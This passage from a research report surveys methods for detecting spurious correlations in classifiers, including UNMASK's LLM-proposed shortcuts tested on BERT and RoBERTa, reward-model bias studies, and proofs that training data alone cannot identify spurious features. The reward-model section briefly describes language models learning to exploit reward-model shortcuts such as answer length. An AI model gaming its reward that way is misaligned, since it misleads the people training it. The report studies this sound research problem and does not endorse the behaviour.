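The main experiment used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 examples. The checks reduced them to 172, and the statistical stage selected ten. Ravuru and Srivastava tested these ten on two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, which are older and much smaller language models than GPT-4o. Both had learned from general text before the researchers trained them on MultiNLI.

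### One pattern from proposal to retraining

One of the ten patterns was a negation word in the second sentence. GPT-4o's code detects it by checking for any of 21 words, such as "no", "never" and "don't".

These words occur in 31.6% of the contradictions. From the other figures that Ravuru and Srivastava report, one can calculate that they occur in about 14% of the remaining pairs. The odds ratio compares the two:

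(0.316 / 0.684) ÷ (0.14 / 0.86) ≈ 2.8

The unrounded figures give a ratio of 2.86. A ratio of 1 would mean that negation was equally common in contradictions and other pairs. To pass, a pattern needs a ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant result. Like Gardner and colleagues, the researchers correct for the number of tests, here by limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. The pattern must then pass again on a separate 30% of the examples.

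The next check uses pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. If the classifier labels these as contradictions more often than it does similar pairs without negation, it may be relying on the word. All ten patterns passed this check on both classifiers. But sentences with and without negation could differ in other ways, so the system also makes edits.

In one edited pair, about temples in Nepal, the first sentence says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, and the second denies this "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote the second sentence to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". It also removed the word "all" from the first sentence, which eliminated other patterns on the list. Qwen3-32B then classified the new pair without being told the original label. An edit counts only if Qwen3-32B's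 answer matches that label.

For each edited pair j, the system calculates

Δpⱼ = p(contradiction | edited pair) − p(contradiction | original pair)

where p is the classifier's probability. The system confirms a pattern if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant. For negation words, BERT's probability fell by 7.9 points on average, and RoBERTa's drop was also large enough to count.

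But the Nepal example shows a weakness in the automatic check. "Cannot" is a negation, but it isn't among the 21 words, so the code counts the pattern as removed. Ravuru and Srivastava told GPT-4o not to swap in synonyms from outside the list, but the check can't enforce that. If BERT treats "cannot" like "not", such edits understate its reliance on negation. The researchers also acknowledge an error in the other direction. Because one edit often removes several patterns, the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

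For retraining, the code divides the training examples into six groups by label and by whether they contain a negation word. The system draws the same number of examples from each group, so that negation no longer predicts contradiction.

### What the system found

The table shows all ten patterns. The drop is BERT's average over three training runs.

| Pattern | Label it goes with | Odds ratio | Drop in probability, in points | Confirmed on BERT? | Confirmed on RoBERTa? |
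|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half the shorter sentence's words shared | Follows | 3.18 | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Follows | 3.08 | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradicts | 5.58 | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
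| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| A word such as "there" or "is" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.35 | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words in both, but negative ones in only one | Contradicts | 8.05 | 10.1 | Yes | No |
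| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

The system confirmed nine patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Both classifiers learned from the same dataset, so statistics about the dataset could not have predicted the difference.

The last pattern has the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance. This evidence is weak because only 27 examples were available. The average drop was larger than for two of the patterns that passed, but by the researchers' own calculation, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

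The researchers tested whether retraining helps using HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, though the second sentence often does not follow from the first. "The judge thanked the lawyer", for example, does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge". Ordinary BERT scored 52.4% because it answered "follows" nearly every time. The best of several retraining methods raised this by 12.58 points to 65.0%, but lowered accuracy on MultiNLI itself by about one point. This method trains the classifier alongside a simple model that uses only the patterns, so the classifier gains less from learning them. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

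On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, a different method worked best, one that retrains only the classifier's last layer. It raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier team had reached 70.1% with the same kind of retraining and hand-labelled groups. BERT's result varied by about two points between runs, so GPT-4o's patterns seem to have worked about as well as the human labels.

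GPT-4o's patterns also covered six of the eight demographic groups in the human labels, leaving out only "male" and "female". Simple word counts missed these groups. The ten single words most typical of toxic comments were all insults, and none of them named a demographic group. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 68.2% with the word counts and the same statistical filtering, and 65.1% with GPT-4o's proposals and no filtering, so the filtering contributed as well.

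This advantage depends on the retraining method. With the method that had done best on HANS in its basic form, plain word counts reached 69.3% and UNMASK only 66.0%. For comments about each of the eight groups, UNMASK's classifier was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the developers of a content filter consider it worse to flag harmless comments or to miss toxic ones.

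### Where the verdict comes from

Ravuru and Srivastava formally define a spurious correlation as any case in which

P(y | a) ≠ P(y)

for a label y and an attribute a. By this definition, every feature that predicts the label is spurious, including the beak of a waterbird. It resembles the criterion of Gardner and colleagues, but without their restriction to single words. The statistical stage therefore can't separate relevant patterns from spurious ones, and neither can the edits, which measure reliance.

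GPT-4o's verdict on whether a pattern is spurious comes mainly from the first-stage prompt. The researchers describe a spurious pattern there as one that correlates with the label but is "not logically necessary for the classification". They also define the task and tell the model to avoid anything essential to it. GPT-4o is given no labels, so it reaches its verdict before anyone has measured a correlation. It can recognise that two sentences can contradict each other without a negation word only if it has learned what a contradiction is.

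Qwen3-32B also needs outside knowledge to check that an edit has preserved the label. For example, it has to recognize that the claim that nobody knows a style conflicts with the claim that temples were built in it. On 1,350 sentence pairs from a collection that people find hard to agree on, Qwen3-32B matched the majority answer 80.3% of the time. The edits were easier to judge. A human reviewer examined 100 edits that Qwen3-32B had accepted and found that 94 had kept the right label.

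The statistical stage has one rule about relevance, which discards any pattern that occurs in more than 90% of the examples with a label, on the assumption that such a pattern is part of the label's definition. The pattern "more than two shared words" occurs in 88.5% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. With a limit of 85%, the rule would have discarded this pattern as part of the definition, although it is one of the best-known shortcuts in the field.

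UNMASK needs no human annotators to find spurious patterns, but it still needs outside knowledge, which it gets from two language models. It isn't clear how much GPT-4o inferred from the examples. It may have learned about the word-overlap and negation shortcuts in MultiNLI from papers that described them years before its release. The prompt also mentions word overlap and length ratios as examples of what the code may calculate. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, proposed the same three main kinds of shortcut, but it had the same prompt and could have learned from the same papers.

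The experiment on film reviews shows why it matters which step decides whether a feature is spurious. The task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the system selected ten patterns from each of two datasets. All of them were expressions of opinion, such as "terrible" or "excellent". Ravuru and Srivastava agree that the task measures such opinions, so GPT-4o had proposed relevant features despite its instructions. Only 13 of the 20 patterns occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them, with an average drop of less than one percentage point.

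The researchers present this as the correct outcome, and in practice it was, because the system didn't treat opinion words as shortcuts. But the edits didn't show that the words were relevant. Reviewers usually express a negative opinion in several ways, so the classifier could still recognise a negative review without the word "terrible".

The result for toxic comments was the opposite. GPT-4o proposed derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a spurious pattern. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, more than for any other pattern, so the system confirmed them as a shortcut. Yet insults are related to toxicity much as "terrible" is related to a bad review. Both also have innocent uses, as when people call themselves idiots, so such uses don't justify different verdicts. The verdicts differed because BERT relied on the insults but not on words like "terrible".

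### Sorting visual concepts

Language models can also judge whether image features are spurious or relevant, provided the features are first translated into words. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) starts with a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that does this translation itself. The model first scores an image on concepts that people can interpret, such as "beach" or "grass", and then predicts the label from those scores. An expert, or a language model in the expert's place, marks each concept "keep" or "remove".

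Deleting the marked concepts is not enough, because others may carry the same information. Enouen and Galhotra therefore reweight the training images. They make a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, so that concepts and labels are no longer related, and train a small model to tell the copy from the original. If η is the probability it assigns to the copy, an image gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

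In Waterbirds, for example, a waterbird on land would get a weight of about 15 and one on water about 0.27 if the small model were perfect and the background were the only marked concept. The method also alters some images, such as by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water, and then retrains the classifier. Worst-group accuracy improved by up to 26% over the original model, and the researchers also report strong results when a language model is the judge.

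The verdict is therefore a list of marked concepts that a person can inspect and change. Enouen and Galhotra point out that an expert may want to keep a "spurious" concept that works well in practice. The system allows this, but it can't mark a concept as spurious for one class and relevant for another.

Other methods differ mainly in what they give the language model. *SpurLens* and similar systems start from the name of a class. *PRISM* (2025) uses a language model to name spurious attributes for models like CLIP, then adjusts those models' internal representations of images to reduce the attributes' influence. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether spurious features explained why small classifiers built on a language model's internal features failed on new data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described what each feature responded to, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance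 to a task. The paper dropped the features that o1 ranked lowest and concluded that spurious features were not the main reason for the failures, which holds only if o1 ranked the features correctly.

### Sorting what makes an answer good

Shortcuts are a particular problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. If a reward model has learned that people tend to prefer long answers, the language model will learn to write long answers whether or not the length helps.

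Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of good and bad answers for testing reward models. In one part, answers of more than 300 words tended to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with preferred answers. In another part, which tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. The researchers call these findings known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model here, so the results concern only the benchmark.

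Some of the verdicts are also questionable. In the part on safety, the strongest pattern was a request for personal information followed by a refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. Refusing such a request is often what makes an answer safe. The names of the houses in *Harry Potter* were also associated with preferred answers. The researchers attribute this to noise, but the names may have been the right answers to a question about the books.

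One alternative is to ask a language model for the relevant features. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this in a method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and the method treats everything else as spurious. The team assumes that the true quality R of an answer A to a question Q depends only on the listed attributes C:

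R(Q, A) = f(Q, C(A))

A language model then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it to ignore everything else, the team pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the question is about tax, for example, two answers about pagodas should get the same score, even if one is longer and has neater headings. This way, nobody needs to name length or headings as spurious. On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, average accuracy improved by up to 5.4%, and the largest gain was 13.2%, in safety.

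Crome therefore depends on the list of good attributes, though not on anyone guessing every possible shortcut. If the list leaves out an attribute that matters, the reward model gets no rewritten examples of it. Crome also assumes that the listed attributes would predict quality equally well if different people judged the answers. This is the instability criterion again, but the list comes from a language model rather than from a comparison of environments.

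*RewardExplainer* (2026) relies on people for part of the judgement. It finds cases where a reward model disagrees with human preferences, proposes explanations, and keeps those that pass a test with counterfactual edits. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the remaining explanations. From 50 pairs of answers, the system identified six possible biases in one reward model, including preferences for needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language, and answers that put a number on their uncertainty. Training on examples designed to counter the biases improved the reward models that the researchers tested. Putting a number on uncertainty could be a way of sounding rigorous, but it can also be appropriate, as when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

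## Whether training data alone can decide

Müller and colleagues have a person judge whether each feature is spurious or relevant, while UNMASK and Crome use language models for most of that judgement. Neither the person nor the language models would be needed if the training examples and labels were enough to decide. A small invented dataset that can be checked by hand helps to show whether they could be.

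### Two cues with the same statistics

Suppose a collection has 500 pictures of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and a program has reduced each picture to two yes-or-no features. One is whether the plumage looks like a waterbird's, and the other is whether the background is water. Each feature matches the label in 90% of the pictures in each class. Within each class the features are independent, so both match in 500 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 405 pictures per class.

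| Plumage matches the label? | Background matches the label? | Pictures in each class |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 405 |
| Yes | No | 45 |
| No | Yes | 45 |
| No | No | 5 |

Swapping the headings of the first two columns would leave the numbers in the table unchanged. An algorithm that receives only the counts therefore has no basis for treating the cues differently, as in the lemon example, and a million pictures in the same proportions wouldn't provide one.

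Real datasets contain pictures rather than counts, and in pictures the cues do differ. The background usually covers more of the frame than the bird, for example, so a programmer could write a rule that treats the cue that covers more pixels as spurious. The rule would be right here, but only because the programmer knows how people photograph birds. It would be wrong for a team that wanted to classify habitats.

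### Adding a second environment

Suppose the collection gains another 1,000 pictures from a different place, again half waterbirds and half landbirds. One cue still matches the label 90% of the time, but the other now matches only 60%.

| Steady cue matches? | Changing cue matches? | Original pictures in each class | New pictures in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 405 | 270 |
| Yes | No | 45 | 180 |
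| No | Yes | 45 | 30 |
| No | No | 5 | 20 |

An algorithm can now tell the cues apart. Under the instability criterion, the cue that dropped to 60% is spurious. This is correct if the new pictures come from a city park, where pigeons gather around the pond and ducks walk on the lawn, because the cue that changed is then the background.

But the photographer might have gone back to the original lakes and woods at dusk. Plumage is hard to make out in poor light, so the plumage cue could drop to 60% while the background cue stayed at 90%. The counts would be the same as for the park, and the algorithm would classify plumage as spurious because it assumes that relevant features keep the same relation to the label everywhere. The counts aren't enough to test that assumption.

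Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, states a version of this assumption formally. Environments may differ in many ways, but the process by which the label arises from its direct causes must be the same in all of them. Even then, stability alone doesn't single out those causes. Suppose plumage determines the label up to some random error, and the dataset also records the camera's brand, which is unrelated to both. Once the plumage is known, the brand adds no information about the label, so plumage and brand together predict the label just as stably as plumage alone.

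Patel proves that the direct causes are the smallest set of features with a stable relation to the label, provided the environments differ enough to expose every effect of the label and every missing cause. An algorithm could therefore search for the smallest stable set, but it would have to test for stability on a limited sample. Two natural tests Patel tried wrongly rejected stable sets 49.3% and 100% of the time, when the intended error rate was 5%. The test Patel chose did better but still rejected stable sets too often.

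### Pizza, sushi and negation

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses artificial restaurant reviews, so the causes of the label are known exactly. Each review has a topic, a verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious", and the task is to decide whether its sentiment is positive or negative. The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective, not on the topic.

The topic can still correlate with the sentiment. Eisenstein uses a number α to control how strongly:

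P(pizza, positive) = P(sushi, negative) = (1 + α) / 4
P(pizza, negative) = P(sushi, positive) = (1 − α) / 4

If α is 0.6, these probabilities are 40% and 10%, so 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any of them would not change the sentiment.

Two further numbers set how often the reviews use negation. A share β₊ of the positive reviews have a plain verb, as in "was delicious", and the rest negate a negative adjective, as in "wasn't disappointing". A share β₋ of the negative reviews have a plain verb, as in "was disappointing", and the rest negate a positive adjective. If both shares are one half, the four combinations are equally common.

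| Verb | Adjective | Sentiment | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | delicious | Positive | 25% |
| wasn't | disappointing | Positive | 25% |
| was | disappointing | Negative | 25% |
| wasn't | delicious | Negative | 25% |

"Delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often in positive and negative reviews. Neither word predicts the sentiment on its own, yet changing either one reverses it. The topic, by contrast, correlates with the sentiment but doesn't affect it.

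Gardner and colleagues treat any correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. This criterion works well on these reviews, where it flags only "pizza". But that result depends on an exact balance that real reviews are unlikely to have. If only 10% of the reviews contained a negation, 90% of those containing "delicious" would be positive, and the criterion would flag that word too. Gardner and colleagues attributed such correlations mainly to the habits of people who write or collect examples, but Eisenstein shows that they also arise when nobody has introduced any bias.

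In his model, a relevant feature can also change its relation to the label. Suppose α is 0.8, so that the topic matches the sentiment 90% of the time, and that 10% of the reviews on one website contain a negation, compared with 40% on another. The adjective then matches the sentiment 90% of the time on the first site and 60% on the second. For every 500 reviews of each sentiment, the counts for topic and adjective are the same as those for the two cues in the bird pictures. An algorithm that discarded the cue whose relation to the label had changed would therefore keep the topic word "pizza" and discard the adjective "delicious".

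An algorithm that considered the verb and the adjective together could avoid this mistake, because the pair determines the sentiment on both sites. Invariant risk minimisation can in principle find such combinations, but it needs the verb, and a dataset may not record whatever changed the relation. In the bird example, the light changed the relation, and neither cue describes the light.

Eisenstein does give a reason to expect the topic to be less reliable in general. How often people write about pizza, and how much they like it, can easily differ between websites, while the meaning of "delicious" hardly changes. This is a good argument for preferring features that affect the label, but it relies on knowledge of how language works, and nobody could derive it from the reviews alone. He concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without domain knowledge. Much of what he means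 by domain knowledge is what this report calls common sense, such as knowing that the sentiment of a film review should stay the same when the actors' names change.

### What would happen if a word changed

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the relation between a word and a label with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is high if replacing the word would usually change the label. The probability of sufficiency is high if adding the word would usually produce the label. For a feature x and a label y, with each average taken over the rest of the text:

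PN = P( the label would not be y if x were replaced | x is present and the label is y )
PS = P( the label would be y if x were added | x is absent and the label is not y )

In one example pair, a differential grows into a large sum over time in the first sentence and "will not grow" in the second. The sentences contradict each other, but probably wouldn't if "not" were replaced with another suitable word, so "not" has a high probability of necessity. Its probability of sufficiency is low, because adding "not" to an arbitrary pair won't reliably produce a contradiction. Both probabilities are close to zero for a director's name in a film review.

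Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, so both "not" and the director's name count as spurious. They admit that by this definition almost any word is spurious, since the context can nearly always override it. But they want models to ignore the name and to use "not" in combination with other words. Steinmann and colleagues' definition would make the name spurious and "not" relevant.

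To show that the difference matters, the team compared two features of sentence pairs from MultiNLI. One was a pair of exclamation marks that the team had added, and the other was the number of words the two sentences share. They balanced the data so that neither feature predicted the label. For each feature, they then trained a classifier on pairs with one value and tested it on pairs with the other.

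For the exclamation marks, accuracy was similar on both kinds of pair. But a classifier trained on pairs that shared many words did poorly on pairs that shared few, even though the training data contained no correlation to exploit. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of pair require different knowledge. Classifying a pair that shares most of its words may only require knowing that "whole" and "entire" mean the same thing, while a pair that shares few may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

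The researchers also tried to erase each feature from the classifier's internal representation. Erasing the exclamation marks did little harm, but erasing the information about shared words substantially lowered accuracy on pairs with many shared words where the second sentence does not follow from the first. They compared only one artificial feature with one natural one, and word overlap is related to many other properties of a sentence, so necessity may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a developer who erased every feature that correlated with the label could clearly damage a classifier.

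Training data alone is not enough to calculate either probability. A dataset may contain a sentence with "not" and its label, but not the label that the same sentence would have had without "not". Counting other sentences without "not" doesn't supply this information, because they differ in other ways. In Eisenstein's balanced reviews, "wasn't" is not correlated with the label, yet its probability of necessity is 1.

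Joshi and colleagues therefore needed counterfactual edits. For each feature, they took 20 examples, had a language model replace the feature with something else that fit, and labelled the results themselves. They roughly estimated the probability of necessity at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for the punctuation. The labelling requires outside knowledge because these edits, unlike UNMASK's, may change the correct label, and someone has to understand the sentence to decide whether they have.

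### Proofs of impossibility

The two bird cues were equally strong, but *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem remains when one cue is stronger than the other. Its example resembles the coloured digits used to test invariant risk minimisation, but has two versions. In one, the label depends on the digit's shape and the colour is spurious, and in the other these roles are reversed. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

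| | Label depends on shape | Label depends on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape, environment 2 | 75% | 70% |
| Shape, both environments pooled | 75% | 75% |
| Colour, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour, environment 2 | 90% | 85% |
| Colour, both environments pooled | 85% | 85% |

The pooled data are identical in both versions, including how often the features match together. An algorithm without access to which environment each image came from must therefore treat both versions alike, and will be wrong about at least one of them.

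Lin and colleagues confirmed this with real images of digits. In their test sets, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. One of the methods, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), is designed to reconstruct missing environment labels. It starts with a reference classifier and divides the examples so that the features this classifier uses look as unstable as possible.

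| Method | Environment labels? | Test accuracy when shape is relevant | Test accuracy when colour is relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference did well when colour was spurious, because its reference classifier had relied on colour. When colour was relevant, the same procedure led the final model to rely on shape. Only the method with environment labels did well in both versions.

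Lin and colleagues' general theorem covers any mixture of environments in which the invariant features directly cause the label. They prove that a different process, with different invariant features, could have produced the same pooled distribution of inputs and labels. The theorem applies to algorithms that receive only the pooled data and make no further assumptions. The researchers point out that methods that succeed without environment labels do make assumptions, often without stating them. Just Train Twice, for example, assumes that its first model relies on the spurious feature.

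Before anyone can judge whether plumage and background are relevant or spurious, a method has to separate them in the pixels. The autoencoder of Müller and colleagues is designed to do this without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that separating features without labels is impossible in general without assumptions about both the models and the data.

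A simple case shows why. Let u be the brightness of the plumage and v the brightness of the background, and suppose that they vary independently and both follow a standard bell curve. Now define

a = (u + v) / √2 and b = (u − v) / √2

The numbers a and b are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve. Someone who has a and b can recover u and v, so a decoder can redraw the same pictures from either pair. No one can tell from the pictures alone which pair is right, but a and b each mix plumage with background, so neither could sensibly be judged spurious or relevant.

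The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. There are always infinitely many ways to mix such factors completely without changing the distribution of the data. Locatello and colleagues proved this only for independent factors, but they expected a similar result for dependent ones. They also stressed that real data may have a structure that makes it possible to separate the factors in practice.

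They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, and found that the settings and the random starting point seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They could not reliably pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. This is a reason not to trust a system like that of Müller and colleagues without checking its output. A person did check the output of their system, so these results don't mean that it failed.

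### Ways around the proofs

Lin and colleagues suggest adding information about each example that might reveal its environment, such as when or where someone collected it. Their method searches for the division of the data that makes spurious features look most unstable. They prove that it finds the invariant features if two main conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions:

- for someone who knows the invariant features, the added information says nothing more about the label;
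- for every spurious feature, the added information allows some division of the data in which its relation to the label varies.

One task was to recognise smiles in the CelebA photographs, with gender as the spurious feature. Using one annotation other than gender, the method scored 47.6% in the worst test environment, the same as ordinary training. With seven, such as age and glasses, it scored 67.3%. Invariant risk minimisation scored 75.0%, but it used environments based on gender.

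When the researchers classified land cover from satellite data and tested on Africa, adding location gave 66.1% accuracy and adding climate gave 62.5%. They attribute the lower accuracy with climate to the fact that climate helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition. Recognising such a violation in advance requires some knowledge of climate and vegetation.

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023) try to remove the need for this knowledge. Their algorithm divides the data using input features that are independent of the label. This is an improvement because independence from the label can be tested. But the proof requires that such features exist and are related to every spurious feature, and the two-cue table has no such features. It also requires "faithfulness", the assumption that independence in the data reflects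 the absence of a causal connection. Eisenstein's balanced reviews violate this assumption because the verb affects the sentiment but is independent of it in the data.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a version of the swapping argument for networks, such as molecules. They then assume that the same part of a network, either the relevant or the spurious one, correlates more strongly with the label in every environment. In their view, this assumption resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues.

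The assumption does not seem to be enough on its own. In the numbers above, colour matches the label more often than shape does in both environments of both versions, so both versions satisfy the assumption. An algorithm would still need to know whether the stronger feature is the spurious one. The method of Chen and colleagues also requires an assistant model that is sensitive to changes between environments, and this requirement may supply the missing information.

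Other researchers have found exceptions to the theorem about separating factors. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) reports that factors can be separated without labels if they influence the data in suitably independent ways (roughly, in perpendicular directions) and at most one of them follows a bell curve. The brightness example has two bell curves, so it is still a counterexample. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) finds that training a classifier can recover the factors up to a linear transformation, under certain assumptions about how the data arise. The change from u and v to a and b is a linear transformation, so plumage and background could remain mixed.

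*On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) lists other kinds of added information, including the order of events and several views of the same scene. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) uses labels from several tasks. Even if one of these approaches separated plumage from background perfectly, it would not determine which feature is relevant and which is spurious.

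Environment labels don't guarantee success either, because the environments may differ too little. In one of the settings that Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the environments differ. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required. They also construct datasets with as few as two environments where an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature but no reasonably fast algorithm could. This result depends on an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related problem.

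### The assumption behind each approach

| Approach | What it uses besides pooled inputs and labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | Environment labels | Relevant relations stay the same, and every spurious one varies |
| Lin and colleagues | Time, place or similar information | This information adds nothing about the label once the relevant features are known, and exposes every spurious one |
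| Tan and colleagues | Nothing | Some features are independent of the label but related to every spurious feature, and faithfulness holds |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | Relevant and spurious parts keep their order of strength, and the assistant model is sensitive to the changes |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels for validation | The model learns the spurious feature first |
| Gardner and colleagues | Nothing | No single word should predict the label |
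| Joshi and colleagues | Edited examples with new labels | Whoever labels the edits understands the task |

Training data can sometimes cast doubt on these assumptions but cannot establish them, so accepting one means relying on outside knowledge. This knowledge can be very general. Someone can assume that a disease produces the same signs in every hospital without knowing what those signs are, and an algorithm can then apply the assumption to thousands of features. The proofs therefore support the claim that pooled inputs and labels are not enough, but not that a person has to judge each feature. However, nobody may notice when a general assumption fails, as it did for the birds at dusk.

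## Whether current models know enough and use what they know

If pooled inputs and labels cannot settle which features are spurious, the missing knowledge has to come from elsewhere. Müller and colleagues turned to people for it. A large language model's broad training doesn't by itself show that the model could replace them. The model might lack the relevant knowledge, or have it and still misclassify features when asked to sort them. It might also correctly answer that a street is not part of a fire hydrant, yet still detect hydrants in pictures of empty streets.

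### Common sense

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of common sense in people and models, and builds on the work of Whiting and Watts. It compares 35 language models with 2,046 people on 4,407 statements, such as "A grain of sand is very small", each of which about 23 people had rated. Both people and models said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would.

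Consensus is the share of statements on which someone's own answer matches the human majority. Awareness is the share on which their guess about the majority is right. The overall score is

√(consensus × awareness)

The models averaged 71.9%, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%. People's scores vary widely too, so the researchers also compared every model with every participant on the 50 statements that participant had rated. Mixtral-8x22B did better than 64.5% of participants, but 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. Claude 3 Opus did better than only about a third of participants.

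These figures probably understate how much models know about ducks and lakes. The score measures agreement with other people, so a model loses points for rejecting the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which only 12 of 21 people accepted. Almost all the models scored significantly higher on statements of fact and statements about the physical world. Most of the models also date from 2024 or earlier. Within model families, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a score 8.6 percentage points higher, though models that users generally prefer did not score significantly better.

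The models were worse at reproducing how divided people are. When the researchers randomly split the participants in half, the two halves' scores for how commonsensical each statement is correlated at 0.60. The correlation between a model's answers and the participants' was at most 0.43, and for GPT-4o it was 0.13. A developer who uses a language model as the only annotator may therefore get a confident verdict on a feature that people would disagree about.

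### Causal judgement

Many judgements about whether a feature is spurious depend on what causes what, as with the asthma pattern. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on 11 questions about a simple situation in which either of two independent causes can produce the same effect.

Rain and a sprinkler can both make a lawn wet, for example. Someone who sees a wet lawn may suspect rain, but should suspect it less after learning that the sprinkler was on. Psychologists call this explaining away, and one can measure it as

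P(rain | wet lawn, sprinkler off) − P(rain | wet lawn, sprinkler on)

The difference was only about 0.1 in the students' answers and much larger in most models' answers. Unlike most models, the students also tended to treat one cause as evidence about the other before they knew anything about the effect, although the instructions described the causes as independent. The questions didn't specify the probabilities, so they had no correct numerical answers, but on both points most models followed the rules of probability more closely than the students did.

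Dettki and colleagues also fitted a formula to each set of answers:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) · (1 − m₁)^C₁ · (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it isn't, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability that an unstated cause produces the effect. If both strengths are 0.8 and b is 0.1, the effect has a probability of 10% without either cause, 82% with one and about 96% with both. The average strength minus b is 0.7 in this example. This difference was higher for most models than for the students, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was close to the maximum of 1, so its answers treated the effect as depending almost entirely on the stated causes.

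That could be a weakness in a judge of spurious features, which may have to identify an unrecorded cause, such as intensive care in the pneumonia project. But the experiment doesn't show that models would miss such a cause. The prompt described two causes and called for a number, so a model that ignored everything else may have been following instructions.

When the team also added irrelevant text to the questions, such as a sentence about interest rates, many models' answers showed less explaining away. Asking the models to reason step by step largely restored it.

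Earlier results were less favourable. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that language models did little better than chance at inferring causation from correlation. A model can also answer a causal question correctly because the question resembles one in its training data. The benchmark *CausalFlip* (2026) guards against this by placing similarly worded questions in the training and test sets so that a model relying on the wording will answer incorrectly.

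### Verdicts compared with human labels

Very few researchers have asked a model which features are spurious and then checked its answers against people's. The closest experiment is in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which builds a test for models that answer questions about images. The team collected GPT-4o's mistakes on existing multiple-choice questions and asked GPT-4o whether a spurious cue could explain each one. Human annotators then reviewed the cases in which it had named a cue.

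| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| All questions | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o blamed a spurious cue | 1,717 |
| Human annotators agreed | 194 |
| The cue lowered a model's accuracy on generated images | 124 |

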